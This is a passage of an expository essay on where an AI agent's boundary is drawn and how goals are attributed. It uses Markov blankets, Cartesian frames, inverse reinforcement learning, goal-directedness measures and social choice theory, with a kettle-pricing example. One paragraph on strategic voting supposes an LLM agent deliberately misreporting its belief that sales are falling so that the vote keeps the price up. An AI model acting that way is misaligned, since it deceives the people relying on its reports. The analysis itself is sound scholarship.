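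The choice of boundary changes the Bellman error, which is the difference between the value a program assigns to a situation and the sum of the reward it should expect next and the value it assigns to whatever follows. Nothing follows in this example, so the Bellman error is 0.5 with the first boundary and 0 with the second. The boundary also changes what a standard theorem guarantees about the learner's performance. With the second boundary, the theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5. With the first, it guarantees only 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5, which is useless in a problem where no reward is below zero and the learner has no choices to make.

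The boundary can also change which policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) is best, as in this story based on one of Jiang's constructions. An agent takes some steps and then reaches two doors, one of which hides a prize. Its earlier steps can raise the chance that the prize is behind door A from 50% to, say, 90%. A sign shows which door is right, but a filter blanks it out. If the filter is part of the environment, the best policy is to make the prize as likely as possible to be behind door A and then open that door, which wins 90% of the time. If the filter is part of the agent, the environment provides a readable sign, so the best policy is to read it and win every time, whatever the earlier steps were.

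Jiang uses the construction to show that an expert who can read the sign may be useless for teaching a learner who can't, because the expert has no reason to do anything sensible before the last step. The construction also bears on goals, which Jiang doesn't discuss. Suppose the agent with the filter works to get the prize behind door A, and then opens door A even on the one occasion in ten when the sign indicates B. If we count the filter as outside the agent, wanting the prize is enough to explain this behavior. If we count it as inside, the agent apparently had the answer and ignored it. An observer who assumed that the agent was choosing rationally would then have to conclude that it wants the prize behind A and doesn't care about the one behind B.

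So an observer can attribute two different goals to the same behaviour, depending on where they draw the agent's boundary. This is a small example of the redescription claim. The observer could keep the simpler goal by adding that the agent has poor eyesight, but that again treats the filter as an obstacle between the agent and the world.

LLM agents have many filters like this. Suppose the kettle shop's scaffold reduces each day's hourly sales to one average before passing it to the model. On Tuesday, sales collapse after lunch, and on Wednesday the price goes up anyway. If the averaging step is part of the agent, the agent had the hourly figures and disregarded them, but if it isn't, the agent had only the average to work with.

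Some quantities, such as the average reward that a fixed policy earns, do not depend on where the agent's boundary is drawn. One can find that average by running the policy many times and averaging the results, without deciding where the agent ends. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, proves a related result for several agents. Treating all but one of them as part of that agent's environment does not change its probable course through the game or its expected reward, as long as the others keep to fixed policies during an episode.

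Each kettle seller's assistant can therefore treat its three rivals as "the market" without getting its own expected profit wrong. But if the rivals learn between episodes, that market keeps changing, even though the rules of the four-player game stay the same. Whether the environment is stable therefore depends on where the agent's boundary is drawn, though moving the boundary doesn't change the prices or sales.

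### Looking for the boundary in the statistics

It would be better if the system itself showed where its boundary was. The best-known proposal of this kind uses Markov blankets, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced as a tool for statistical inference. A set of variables is a Markov blanket around some part of a system if, once we know the blanket, the inside tells us nothing more about the outside. In symbols:

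p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues gave blankets a much larger role in the free energy principle, a theory that living things maintain themselves by minimising a quantity called free energy. The theory divides a blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. A thermostat's temperature reading would be a sensory state and its switch an active one.

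We can easily find a blanket around a language model. The activity inside the network during a forward pass depends only on the weights and the context, so once we know those, we learn nothing more about that activity from the shop's catalogue. But the requests through which the scaffold reads sales figures and changes prices look like another blanket, around the whole agent. In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) expect this sort of nesting in biology, where blankets around cells combine into a blanket around the organism. Nested blankets are compatible with the view that different units have different goals, but finding them doesn't help us choose which unit to consider.

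Blankets may also be too common to identify agents. According to *One person's modus ponens* (2022), mathematicians have proved that the probability of finding a blanket in a system approaches 1 as the system gets more complicated, at least for "soft" blankets, which don't seal the inside off completely. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) suggests that blankets may be too rare under the stricter, traditional definition. The theory's founders assumed that a blanket appears wherever inside and outside have no direct connection. They took this intuition from networks without feedback loops, but feedback is what makes an LLM an agent, since its actions change what it reads next.

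Whether there is a blanket also depends on what the observer treats as unknown. Suppose the four sellers' assistants all run on one model, whose weights are secret. If we looked inside one conversation, we might discover that the network has a strong bias towards round numbers. That would improve our guesses about the other three sellers' prices even if we had read every word of the first conversation, so the text doesn't screen that conversation off from the others. The model's developer, who knows the weights, would learn nothing new by looking, so for the developer each conversation has its own blanket.

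*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2021) makes the general criticism by distinguishing "Pearl blankets", which are features of a statistician's model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be physical boundaries between an agent and the world. Finding a Pearl blanket doesn't establish that there is a Friston blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues think this leaves the theory's supporters with a dilemma. They can keep the original concept, from which nothing follows about where a mind or an organism ends, or they can add philosophical premises that turn it into a real boundary, in which case the conclusion rests on those premises and not on the mathematics.

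*The empire strikes back* (2021) replies that the two blankets are a single idea in two mathematical settings, one for static inference and one for systems that change over time. It adds that one can treat the whole theory as a useful tool. This seems to concede the point that matters for goals, because a tool for modelling a system doesn't settle where the system ends. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), Seth, Korbak and Tschantz see a continuum between tool and reality where Bruineberg and colleagues see two camps. *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* uses the theory rather than attacking it, and describes a blanket as something that "we use to stipulatively individuate a system", which makes the blanket sound a lot like a choice.

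*Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) suggests that anything that learns by acting has to represent its own boundary, because it needs to tell the effects of its actions from what would have happened anyway. An LLM agent that reads "price changed to £38" in a log has to work out whether it or the shop owner made the change. If it reliably treats the scaffold's actions as its own, that is a fact about the system, not about the observer. The agent could still be wrong about where it ends, as people are sometimes wrong about which decisions were their own.

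### Cartesian frames

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) provides a way to compare different boundaries between an agent and its environment, rather than a way to find the correct one. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of acts A for the agent, a set of states E for the environment, and a function that gives the resulting world for each pair. It amounts to a table with a row for each act and a column for each state.

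Suppose the kettles currently cost £36. The model can write "38" or "41", the scaffold can apply the new price or hold the old one, and the day can be busy or quiet. If model and scaffold together are the agent, the table looks like this:

| | Busy day | Quiet day |
|---|---|---|
| Write 38, apply | £38, busy | £38, quiet |
| Write 41, apply | £41, busy | £41, quiet |
| Write 38, hold | £36, busy | £36, quiet |
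| Write 41, hold | £36, busy | £36, quiet |

The last two rows are identical, and Garrabrant and colleagues treat acts with identical results as the same act, so this agent has only three options. This number depends on how finely we describe the world. If the worlds included a log of what the model wrote, all four rows would be different.

To get the model's own frame, we move the scaffold's choice from the rows into the columns, which Garrabrant and colleagues call externalizing. The new table rearranges the same outcomes into two rows, "write 38" and "write 41", and four columns, one for each combination of "apply" or "hold" with "busy" or "quiet". The reverse operation, internalizing, turns the model's frame back into the agent's.

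The rearrangement changes what the agent can do. In Garrabrant's original post, *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, an agent can ensure something if at least one row makes it true in every column, and can prevent it if at least one row makes it false in every column. It controls whatever it can both ensure and prevent. The model and scaffold together control whether the price is £38. The model alone can prevent that price by writing 41, but it can't ensure it, because the scaffold might hold. Someone who says the model "set the price to £38" is therefore using the larger frame, perhaps without realising it.

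A safety rule in the scaffold shows a second way to get a smaller agent out of a larger one. If the software refuses any price below £35, we can represent the rule by deleting rows, which leaves the agent with fewer options in the same environment. Garrabrant and colleagues call this committing, and prove that every relation between an agent and its subagent breaks down into a commitment followed by an externalization. We can therefore treat a system prompt that includes "protect the margin" either as a commitment the agent has made or as something in the environment that the model has to deal with.

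The mathematics makes the boundary question precise but gives no reason to prefer either description. Any frame's rows and columns can also be swapped, which here makes the shoppers the agent and the pricing system their environment. Frames don't describe what an agent wants or will do. The theory assumes that the agent chooses freely among its rows, even when part of the "agent" is a few lines of ordinary software.

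### The objection that agency becomes a matter of perspective

If so many boundaries are acceptable, agency might seem to be a fact about observers. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to Abel and colleagues in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*. They think that if agency depends on the chosen frame, it is a property of perspective rather than an objective feature of a system.

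They propose classifying systems by how they process information. A Class I system passes its input on without changing it in kind, and has no memory. A Class II system transforms its input according to a fixed rule, and may have a memory. In a Class III system, the rule changes as a result of what the system has done before. They argue that only Class III systems can be agents, although being in Class III isn't enough.

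However, the class also depends on where the boundary is drawn. An LLM in ordinary use has fixed weights, so if the system is the model alone, its rule never changes and it can't be an agent. If the system also includes a file in which the scaffold keeps the model's notes on what worked last week, the way it handles a customer's complaint changes with its own past activity, which looks like Class III. Nothing physical has changed, only whether we count the notes as part of the system. Even a thermostat is hard to classify. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers use "bang-bang" to mean control that switches fully on or fully off.

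*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* similarly aims to keep verdicts about agency from varying with the observer. It looks for laws that belong to the agent itself and hold at a coarse-grained level of description, but someone still has to choose which coarse-graining to use.

A better reply to the objection is that a quantity can depend on a frame of reference and still be objective. If a passenger walks forward at 5 km/h in a train travelling at 100 km/h, her speed is 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Anyone who says she is moving at 40 km/h relative to the ground is wrong. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* treats its own definitions this way. It regards its choices as part of specifying the subject, and it compares systems only when those choices match.

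Some measures of agency depend on where the agent's boundary is drawn. Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, evolved small simulated creatures that moved left or right to catch or avoid falling blocks. Each creature had a "brain" of up to eight on/off nodes, including up to two sensors and two motors. For every movement, the researchers calculated how much of the cause lay in the sensors and how much in the hidden nodes between sensors and motors. Hidden nodes made up a larger share of the direct causes of movement in creatures that evolved with one sensor than in those that evolved with two. Anyone repeating the calculation with the same nodes and the same boundary should get the same figures. Counting one of the hidden nodes as part of the environment would change the figures, but they would be no less objective.

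### What stays the same

In the comparison with speed, physicists have a rule for converting from one frame to another (add 100) and know of quantities that are the same in both, such as the distance between the passenger and the door ahead of her at any moment. No one has shown anything similar for agency, and without it, "relative to a frame" might mean only that the answers disagree.

The average reward of a fixed policy is the same wherever we put the boundary. Jiang reworked the analysis of a standard learning algorithm so that its assumptions and guarantees hold for every boundary or for none. The definitions of Cartesian frames also imply that the model and scaffold together can ensure anything the model can ensure alone.

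There is much less theory about how to translate goals from one way of dividing up a system to another. We can sometimes work out the whole agent's goal from its parts. If the model's goal is to follow its instructions and the prompt includes "protect the margin", then the agent made up of both has the goal of protecting the margin. But we can't work out the model's goal from the agent's, because a model whose goal was to protect the margin for its own sake would produce an agent with the same goal.

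The results of interventions are a good candidate for what stays the same across frames, because they don't depend on where anyone draws the boundaries. If the owner deletes the line about the margin, the price either comes down or it doesn't. On this view, goals are summaries of those results, and the summaries differ from frame to frame. A realist about goals would want more than this, but it is enough to make some attributions false.

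### Whether a choice has to be arbitrary

Abel and colleagues move rather quickly from "this depends on a choice" to "this depends on an arbitrary choice". A choice is arbitrary only if there is no reason to make it one way rather than another. The scale of a map is a choice, for example, but a walker has good reason to choose a local map over a map of the whole of Europe.

Jiang describes a boundary that is mathematically valid but plainly bad. Any game with dice can be redescribed as a game without chance if the state of the environment includes every future roll. The best policy in that game requires knowing all the rolls in advance, so it is a hopeless standard for a real player, who cannot see them.

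Choosing frames by their predictive power would rule this boundary out. One could take a few months of records from the kettle shop, find the simplest goal that fits them for each boundary, and see which goal best predicts the following month. Something should change during that month, such as the prompt or the sales summaries, because fitting an undisturbed routine doesn't test a goal much.

This wouldn't remove every choice. A fair comparison requires the competing frames to predict the same things, and someone has to decide whether those are the model's words, the shop's prices or the whole market. Someone also has to decide how much accuracy to trade for simplicity, and two frames might still tie. But there are reasons for these decisions, and after they are made the records can show that a boundary was a poor one. For example, the shop owner deciding whether to remove the averaging step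 needs a boundary that separates the averaging from the model. With a single boundary around the whole agent, "it ignores bad news" might predict Wednesday's price quite well, but it would give the owner no reason to expect that passing on the hourly figures would change anything.

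## Formal measures of goal-directedness and what they are relative to

To compare boundaries by how well the goals attributed under each one predict behaviour, we need a way to score a goal against a record of what the system did. This is difficult because any behaviour fits a great many goals, a problem known from inverse reinforcement learning.

### Why behaviour does not fix a goal

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out all the reward functions that would make an agent's observed behaviour optimal. There are many, including the zero reward, which makes any behaviour optimal. To choose among them, Ng and Russell suggested picking a reward function under which the observed behaviour does better than the alternatives by as much as possible.

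Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which actions are best. Watching the agent in other environments can remove some of the rest. A seller who charges £38 when that price earns the most might want profit or might just like the number. If the most profitable price falls to £35, we can find out which by seeing whether the seller lowers the price. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that, for agents that follow one kind of noisy policy, seeing them pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments is enough to identify that reward.

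These methods assume we know how an agent's goals lead to its actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They split an agent into a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns a reward function into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. If we know only the policy, any R is possible, because some planner would always produce π from it. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help, since the planner can account for whatever the agent does there too.

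Simplicity can't be relied on to pick out a sensible pair of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they find three absurd pairs that are about as simple as any pair can be. In the first, the agent wants nothing, and its planner produces π whatever the reward is. In the second, the agent wants to do exactly what it does at each moment, and its planner picks whatever is best right now. In the third, the agent hates everything it does, and its planner always picks the worst option. A program for any sensible pair already contains enough to work out π, and a few more lines turn π into one of the absurd pairs, so the shortest program for an absurd pair can't be much longer than the shortest program for a sensible one.

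The sensible pair is probably longer, because it has to record exactly how the agent falls short of rationality. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person's planner would have to include the size of that effect, for chocolate and for wine. (This step is a conjecture that they argue for. The rest is proved, for any reasonable choice of programming language.)

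Simplicity also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. Negating both the reward and the planner leaves the policy unchanged. A profitable shop may be seeking profit competently, or it may be seeking losses with complete incompetence. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we reject the second explanation because of what we already assume about agents. They call these "normative assumptions", and observation cannot supply them.

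In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove that every system that turns inputs into outputs has at least one interpretation in terms of beliefs and goals, though it may be trivial. We therefore learn little from finding a goal that fits, and have to ask whether it fits better than some alternative or still fits after we change something.

### Agents against devices

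Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, take the first approach, with mechanical rules as the alternative. A "device" reacts to its inputs according to a rule, perhaps with some random errors. An "agent" has a goal and usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. If the two hypotheses are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

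M_agent is the probability of the system's actions, given its inputs, averaged over a list of possible goals and different error rates. M_device is the same kind of average over possible rules.

"Agents and Devices" tests its method on a triangle moving around a maze that contains four coloured balloons. A device chooses each move from what is directly in front of it and which way it last moved, which allows more than a hundred trillion different rules. An agent has only four possible goals, one for each balloon. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. When it ran in circles, the device explanation was much more probable. A winding route that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away was still attributed to an agent, because that balloon was hard to reach by accident.

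In another run, the triangle set off towards the magenta balloon, then turned round and went to the green one. Assuming that agents can never change their goals, the triangle looked much more like a device than an agent. When Orseau and colleagues allowed for agents that occasionally switch goals, it looked far more like an agent. The triangle's path was the same in both calculations, so the result depended on which hypotheses were included.

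Orseau and colleagues assume "a clearly identified system" with given inputs and outputs, and whether the system looks like an agent or a device depends a good deal on what those are. In the maze, the agents plan with the whole map, but the devices see only one square ahead. If devices could read their own coordinates, some simple rules would also lead to the magenta balloon, although there would be many more rules to average over. Likewise, before calculating whether the kettle agent's prices look like those of a device, someone has to decide whether its input is the hourly sales figures or the daily average that the scaffold passes on.

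### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this comparison considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, but it isn't trying to, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. They therefore count a system as an agent only if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

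In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chooses 75% of the time and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, a mouse that wants cheese will start going left once it has had enough trials to learn this. It will also go left if the cheese is still mostly on the right but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

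In symbols, let m and m′ be two ways in which the world could turn actions into outcomes. The system adapts if, for some such pair,

P(policy | do(m)) ≠ P(policy | do(m′))

where "do(m)" means that the experimenter makes the world work in way m and gives the system a chance to find out.

The experimenter also cuts some of the connections to find out what the adaptation is for. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means of getting the cheese. The mouse should also stop adapting when its choice no longer affects anything. If it keeps adapting, the adaptation wasn't for the sake of an outcome.

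A thermostat fails this test because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that a trained reinforcement learning policy usually isn't an agent once it is frozen, but the training process is. Choosing the unit therefore involves deciding how far back in time to go as well as which parts to include.

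LLMs are a less clear case. Their weights are frozen too, but a model can recommend a lower price after reading in its context that customers have become more sensitive to price. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) extend the definition to allow for this. They treat agency as a matter of degree that depends on how a system generates actions, represents their outcomes and adapts. They say LLMs show "contextual" adaptation, in which behaviour changes with the conversation while the parameters stay the same.

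### One learning system, drawn as one agent or two

Kenton and colleagues also apply their method to an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts how much reward each possible action would bring, and the actor uses those predictions to choose an action.

Suppose there are two levers, one paying £3 and the other £5. The critic has learned these amounts, so the actor pulls the £5 lever. If an experimenter swaps the payments, the critic revises its predictions and the actor changes levers. But if the experimenter also holds the critic's predictions fixed, the actor keeps pulling the same lever, which now pays only £3.

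The method finds two agents here. The critic's goal is to predict reward accurately. Its utility is −(R − Y)², where R is the actual reward and Y is the reward predicted for the chosen action. The actor's goal is a high Y, so neither agent has R itself as its goal. However, if we leave the critic's predictions and errors out of the model and keep only the action, its effect on the world and the reward, the method finds one agent, whose goal is a high R. Kenton and colleagues regard both descriptions as accurate, although the second is less detailed.

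They reject a third description, in which the critic is the only agent and the actor is part of its environment. Analysing that diagram would lead to the wrong conclusion that the system has no incentive to influence the reward. So there can be two good ways to divide a system without every division being good.

The method's results also depend on which variables the researcher includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermometer, its blueprint, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the model, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the goal. If the researcher leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the researcher instead leaves out whether the readings are correct, the blueprint is still the decision, but the goal becomes producing that kind of thermometer. Kenton and colleagues call the choice of variables a frame,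 a term Abel and colleagues later used for the observer's choices. They advise including the variables we care about, and only those we know how to measure and change.

The method also treats a person and a robot that share exactly the same goal as a single agent, which Kenton and colleagues themselves consider wrong. This happens because the method distinguishes agents by their goals, so it can't separate agents that have the same one. If all four kettle assistants wanted a high market price and nothing else, it would presumably count them as one agent.

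### Scoring a goal by what it predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) returns to prediction, but compares predictions based on a goal with random guessing. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), gives a score instead of a yes or no. Unlike Kenton and colleagues' method, MEG needs no separate variables for how the world works. That method can find an agent in a diagram that includes those variables and none in a diagram of the same situation that leaves them out.

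To calculate MEG, we first choose a decision, the information available when the system makes it, and a utility function U that represents the goal. We then need to know what behaviour the goal predicts. MacDermott and colleagues don't assume that the system is good at getting what it wants. For each level of success, they take the most random policy that achieves it. For a single decision, these policies have the form

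π_β(d | s) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of option d in situation s)

When β is 0, the choice is completely random. As β increases, the policy picks the best option more and more reliably. The score is the best improvement over guessing that any of these policies can achieve:

MEG = max over β of the average of [log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)]

where n is the number of options and the average is over what the system really does. If there are several decisions, we add up the terms for all of them. With logarithms to base 2, the score is in bits.

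In their first example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right and then picks a direction. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit (0.69 in the natural logarithms they use). One that goes to it 80% of the time scores about 0.28 bits, and one that moves at random scores 0.

The formula for π_β is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann said we would need, since it restricts how a system can get from its goal to its actions. It still doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite, because β can be negative. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit for "get the cheese". MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they are measuring how unlikely the performance is to be an accident. They also mention a signed version, in which the score is negative if the system does worse than random.

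Often we don't know what the goal might be, so we choose some target variables, consider every utility function that depends only on them, and take the highest score. If the targets include the system's own actions, any system without randomness gets the highest possible score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it did. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's second absurd pair again, and MacDermott and colleagues conclude that there would be little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes.

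Leaving out a target variable can cause the opposite problem. A system that follows instructions may seem to have no consistent goal unless the instruction is one of the target variables. Suppose the kettle shop's prompt alternates between "protect the margin" and "clear the stock". The agent will look erratic if the margin is the only target, but the same prices can give a high score if the instruction is included as well.

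Another of their experiments shows that an unspecified goal can fit an agent's behaviour better than the specified one. An agent moved around a small grid towards a goal region. As the region grew from one square to four, the score of the best possible policy for the specified goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. But when MacDermott and colleagues searched for the utility function that fitted best, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better.

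A low score may also reflect a lack of skill, so *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares what an agent achieves with what it could achieve if it fully used its capabilities.

### A controller and an actuator

A small machine shows how the score depends on the unit. A target appears on the left or the right with equal chance. A controller detects the target and sends the message "left" or "right". An actuator, which can't detect the target, moves in the direction given in the message. The controller's code is correct, so the machine reaches the target every time.

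Take the actuator as the unit. Its input is the message and its decision is which way to move. Random guessing gives each direction a probability of 1/2. The goal "match the message", with β as large as we like, gives a probability of 1 to the move that the actuator makes. The score is therefore

log₂(1) − log₂(1/2) = 0 + 1 = 1 bit

which is the most that one choice between two options can score. If the whole machine is the unit, the message is an internal detail and the input is the position of the target. "Reach the target" now gives a probability of 1 to every move, so it also gains 1 bit over guessing.

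Now suppose someone reverses the controller's code, so that it sends "left" when the target is on the right. The actuator still does what every message says, and "match the message" still scores 1 bit. The whole machine moves away from the target every time. By MacDermott and colleagues' main definition, however, its score for "reach the target" hasn't changed, because perfect failure is as predictable as perfect success. We need the signed version to show that the machine's goal has flipped:

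| Unit and goal | Correct code | Reversed code |
|---|---|---|
| Actuator: match the message | +1 bit | +1 bit |
| Actuator: reach the target | +1 bit | −1 bit |
| Whole machine: reach the target | +1 bit | −1 bit |
| Whole machine: avoid the target | −1 bit | +1 bit |

The second row shows that the actuator's score alone doesn't establish which goal it has. While the code is correct, the message and the target always agree, so "reach the target" predicts the actuator's moves just as well as "match the message". To tell the two goals apart, we have to change the controller. If the controller picked between its two codes at random each time, the message would carry no information about the target, so "reach the target" would gain nothing for the actuator, while "match the message" would still gain 1 bit.

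The actuator stayed the same when the code changed, so it makes more sense to say that its goal was to match the message all along and that the machine's goal changed. If the actuator's goal had been to reach the target, editing a different component would have reversed that goal. The two attributions are compatible, and together they are a small, exact example of the redescription claim, in which the same movements support attributing different goals to different units.

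The other two measures give different results for this machine. By Kenton and colleagues' test, an actuator wired to obey isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if its movements had different effects. The whole machine isn't an agent either, since its code is fixed. If a programmer notices that the machine keeps missing and repairs the code, the machine and programmer together are an agent.

Orseau and colleagues' measure gives the actuator and the whole machine the same probability of being an agent. Suppose the devices are rules that react only to the current input, and the agents want either to match the input or to do the opposite. For ten correct moves, five in each direction, the formulas from the maze give M_agent = 1/11 and M_device = 1/36. The probability of an agent is then 36/47, or about 77%, for either unit. The measure therefore gives no reason to prefer either unit here,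 even though changing the code would affect the two units' goals differently.

### Which unit to measure

Once we have chosen the unit, the goal and the variables, the score is a matter of fact. The actuator scores 1 bit for "match the message" whoever does the calculation. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, nevertheless conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They argue that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. An interpretationist can accept that, because interpretationists think goal attribution is about fit.

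Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are also less damaging than they seem. They imagine a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that has none, and a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. Nothing the mouse does in either maze affects the outcome, so MEG is 0 for every behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as a sign that the measure can't distinguish a mouse with the goal from one without it. That is true of those mazes, but as MacDermott and colleagues point out, a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't mean there is no goal. A better experiment would put the mouse in a maze where its choices matter.

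Their objection about granularity is better. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Swapping the cheese for a different piece or bread would rule out some of these goals, but there are always finer distinctions that nobody has tested. The grid experiment had the same problem, since the narrower goal predicted better only because the agent had one starting point. Starting the agent on the other side of the goal region might have favoured the broader goal.

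They also consider two mice competing for the same cheese. If one mouse moves away from it, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Modelling what each mouse thinks the other will do quickly becomes impractical, because the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. It is much easier to treat the other mouse as part of the environment, but this can change the question. For example, if we scored one kettle assistant while keeping the other three sellers' prices fixed, those sellers could no longer retaliate when it undercut them, and retaliation may be the reason that a high price served its goal.

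None of these methods determines which unit to analyse. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) gives a way to check whether a machine's internal state changes as beliefs should under Bayes' rule, and whether its actions are optimal given those beliefs and some goal. This uses more information than behaviour alone, but someone still has to specify which machine to check. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that how coarsely a researcher describes a system may affect whether their method finds any agents in it.

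We also can't just choose the unit with the highest score, because the maximum MEG increases with the number of decisions and options. If we treat the controller's message and the actuator's movement as two decisions by one unit, the maximum is 2 bits instead of 1. Dividing each score by its maximum doesn't help with the original comparison, because the actuator and the whole machine both score 100%.

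This matters most for groups. Miehling and colleagues argue that researchers underestimate AI systems by concentrating on individual models, and that a collection of fairly simple LLM agents can have a collective agency that its members lack. Suppose we tried to use MEG to show this for the four kettle assistants. Each chooses between £37 and £41, and all four choose £41 every time. Each assistant scores 1 bit for "keep my price high", and the group scores 4 bits for "keep prices high". The group's score is higher only because it includes four decisions. Four sellers who liked charging £41 and had never exchanged a message would score the same.

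## Theory of how the goals of parts relate to the goal of the whole

Adding up the scores of four pricing assistants doesn't show that the group has a goal of its own. A more direct approach is to work out what the members' beliefs and goals imply for the group. Social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual opinions into joint decisions, has some exact results on this.

### Consistent members, inconsistent group

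Suppose the kettle shop replaces its assistant with three LLM agents that vote. Their instructions are to cut the price if sales are falling and a rival is cheaper, and otherwise to leave it alone.

| | Are sales falling? | Is a rival cheaper? | Cut the price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every agent applies the instructions correctly, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The price stays where it is if the scaffold counts the votes in the last column, but falls if the scaffold counts the votes on the premises and then applies the instructions. Pettit, in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, finds the same ambiguity in the ideal of deliberative democracy, which does not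 specify whether people should debate the premises and then vote on the conclusion, or vote on the premises and accept whatever follows.

The two procedures can also disagree in the opposite direction. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* describes three judges who must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the appellant to confess. One judge finds only inadmissible evidence, another finds only a forced confession, and the third finds neither. A vote on the outcome grants the retrial by two to one, although a majority rejects each ground.

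In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved an impossibility theorem, which *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus* summarises. No voting rule can always give complete and consistent answers to questions linked like those in the table if it has to cope with any consistent opinions the members might hold, treat all members alike, and settle every question in the same way, using only the votes on that question. The table is the proof for three voters. "Sales are falling", "a rival is cheaper" and "don't cut the price" each have two supporters. A rule that only counts votes and treats every question alike has to accept all three or reject all three, and its answers are inconsistent either way.

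To avoid contradicting itself, a group therefore has to give something up. Usually it lets its answers to some questions settle others, so it may adopt a view that most of its members reject, such as that the price should fall. List and Pettit conclude that a group with a stable procedure of this kind can be an agent in its own right, and that descriptions of its beliefs and wants aren't just shorthand for what most members believe and want. The members' votes and the procedure still determine everything the group does.

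Critics reply that this overlooks strategic voting. If agent B knows that the votes on the premises will decide the outcome, it can keep the price up by voting "no" on whether sales are falling, even though it believes they are. The group's official view is then that sales are holding up, and the best explanation for that view is B's goal of keeping the price up. This objection is weaker for some AI systems than for human committees, because the scaffold can collect each agent's answers without revealing how they will be combined.

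*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) compares AI systems with companies. Both are nonhuman, goal-directed agents that affect the social world, and List tentatively argues that both might, under certain conditions, bear responsibility and have limited rights. The comparison concerns single AI systems, so it doesn't establish that a team of AI agents is itself an agent in addition to its members. By List and Pettit's reasoning, the team would also need a procedure that keeps its decisions consistent over time, which some scaffolds have, while others only count votes.

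Preferences can go wrong in the same way as judgements. Suppose the three agents also choose next month's promotion:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Discount | Free delivery | Free tea |
| Agent B | Free delivery | Free tea | Discount |
| Agent C | Free tea | Discount | Free delivery |

Two of the three agents prefer the discount to free delivery, two prefer free delivery to free tea, and two prefer free tea to the discount. This is a Condorcet cycle, in which the group has no consistent ranking even though each agent does. If the scaffold holds a vote between two promotions and then another between the winner and the third, the promotion left until last will win.

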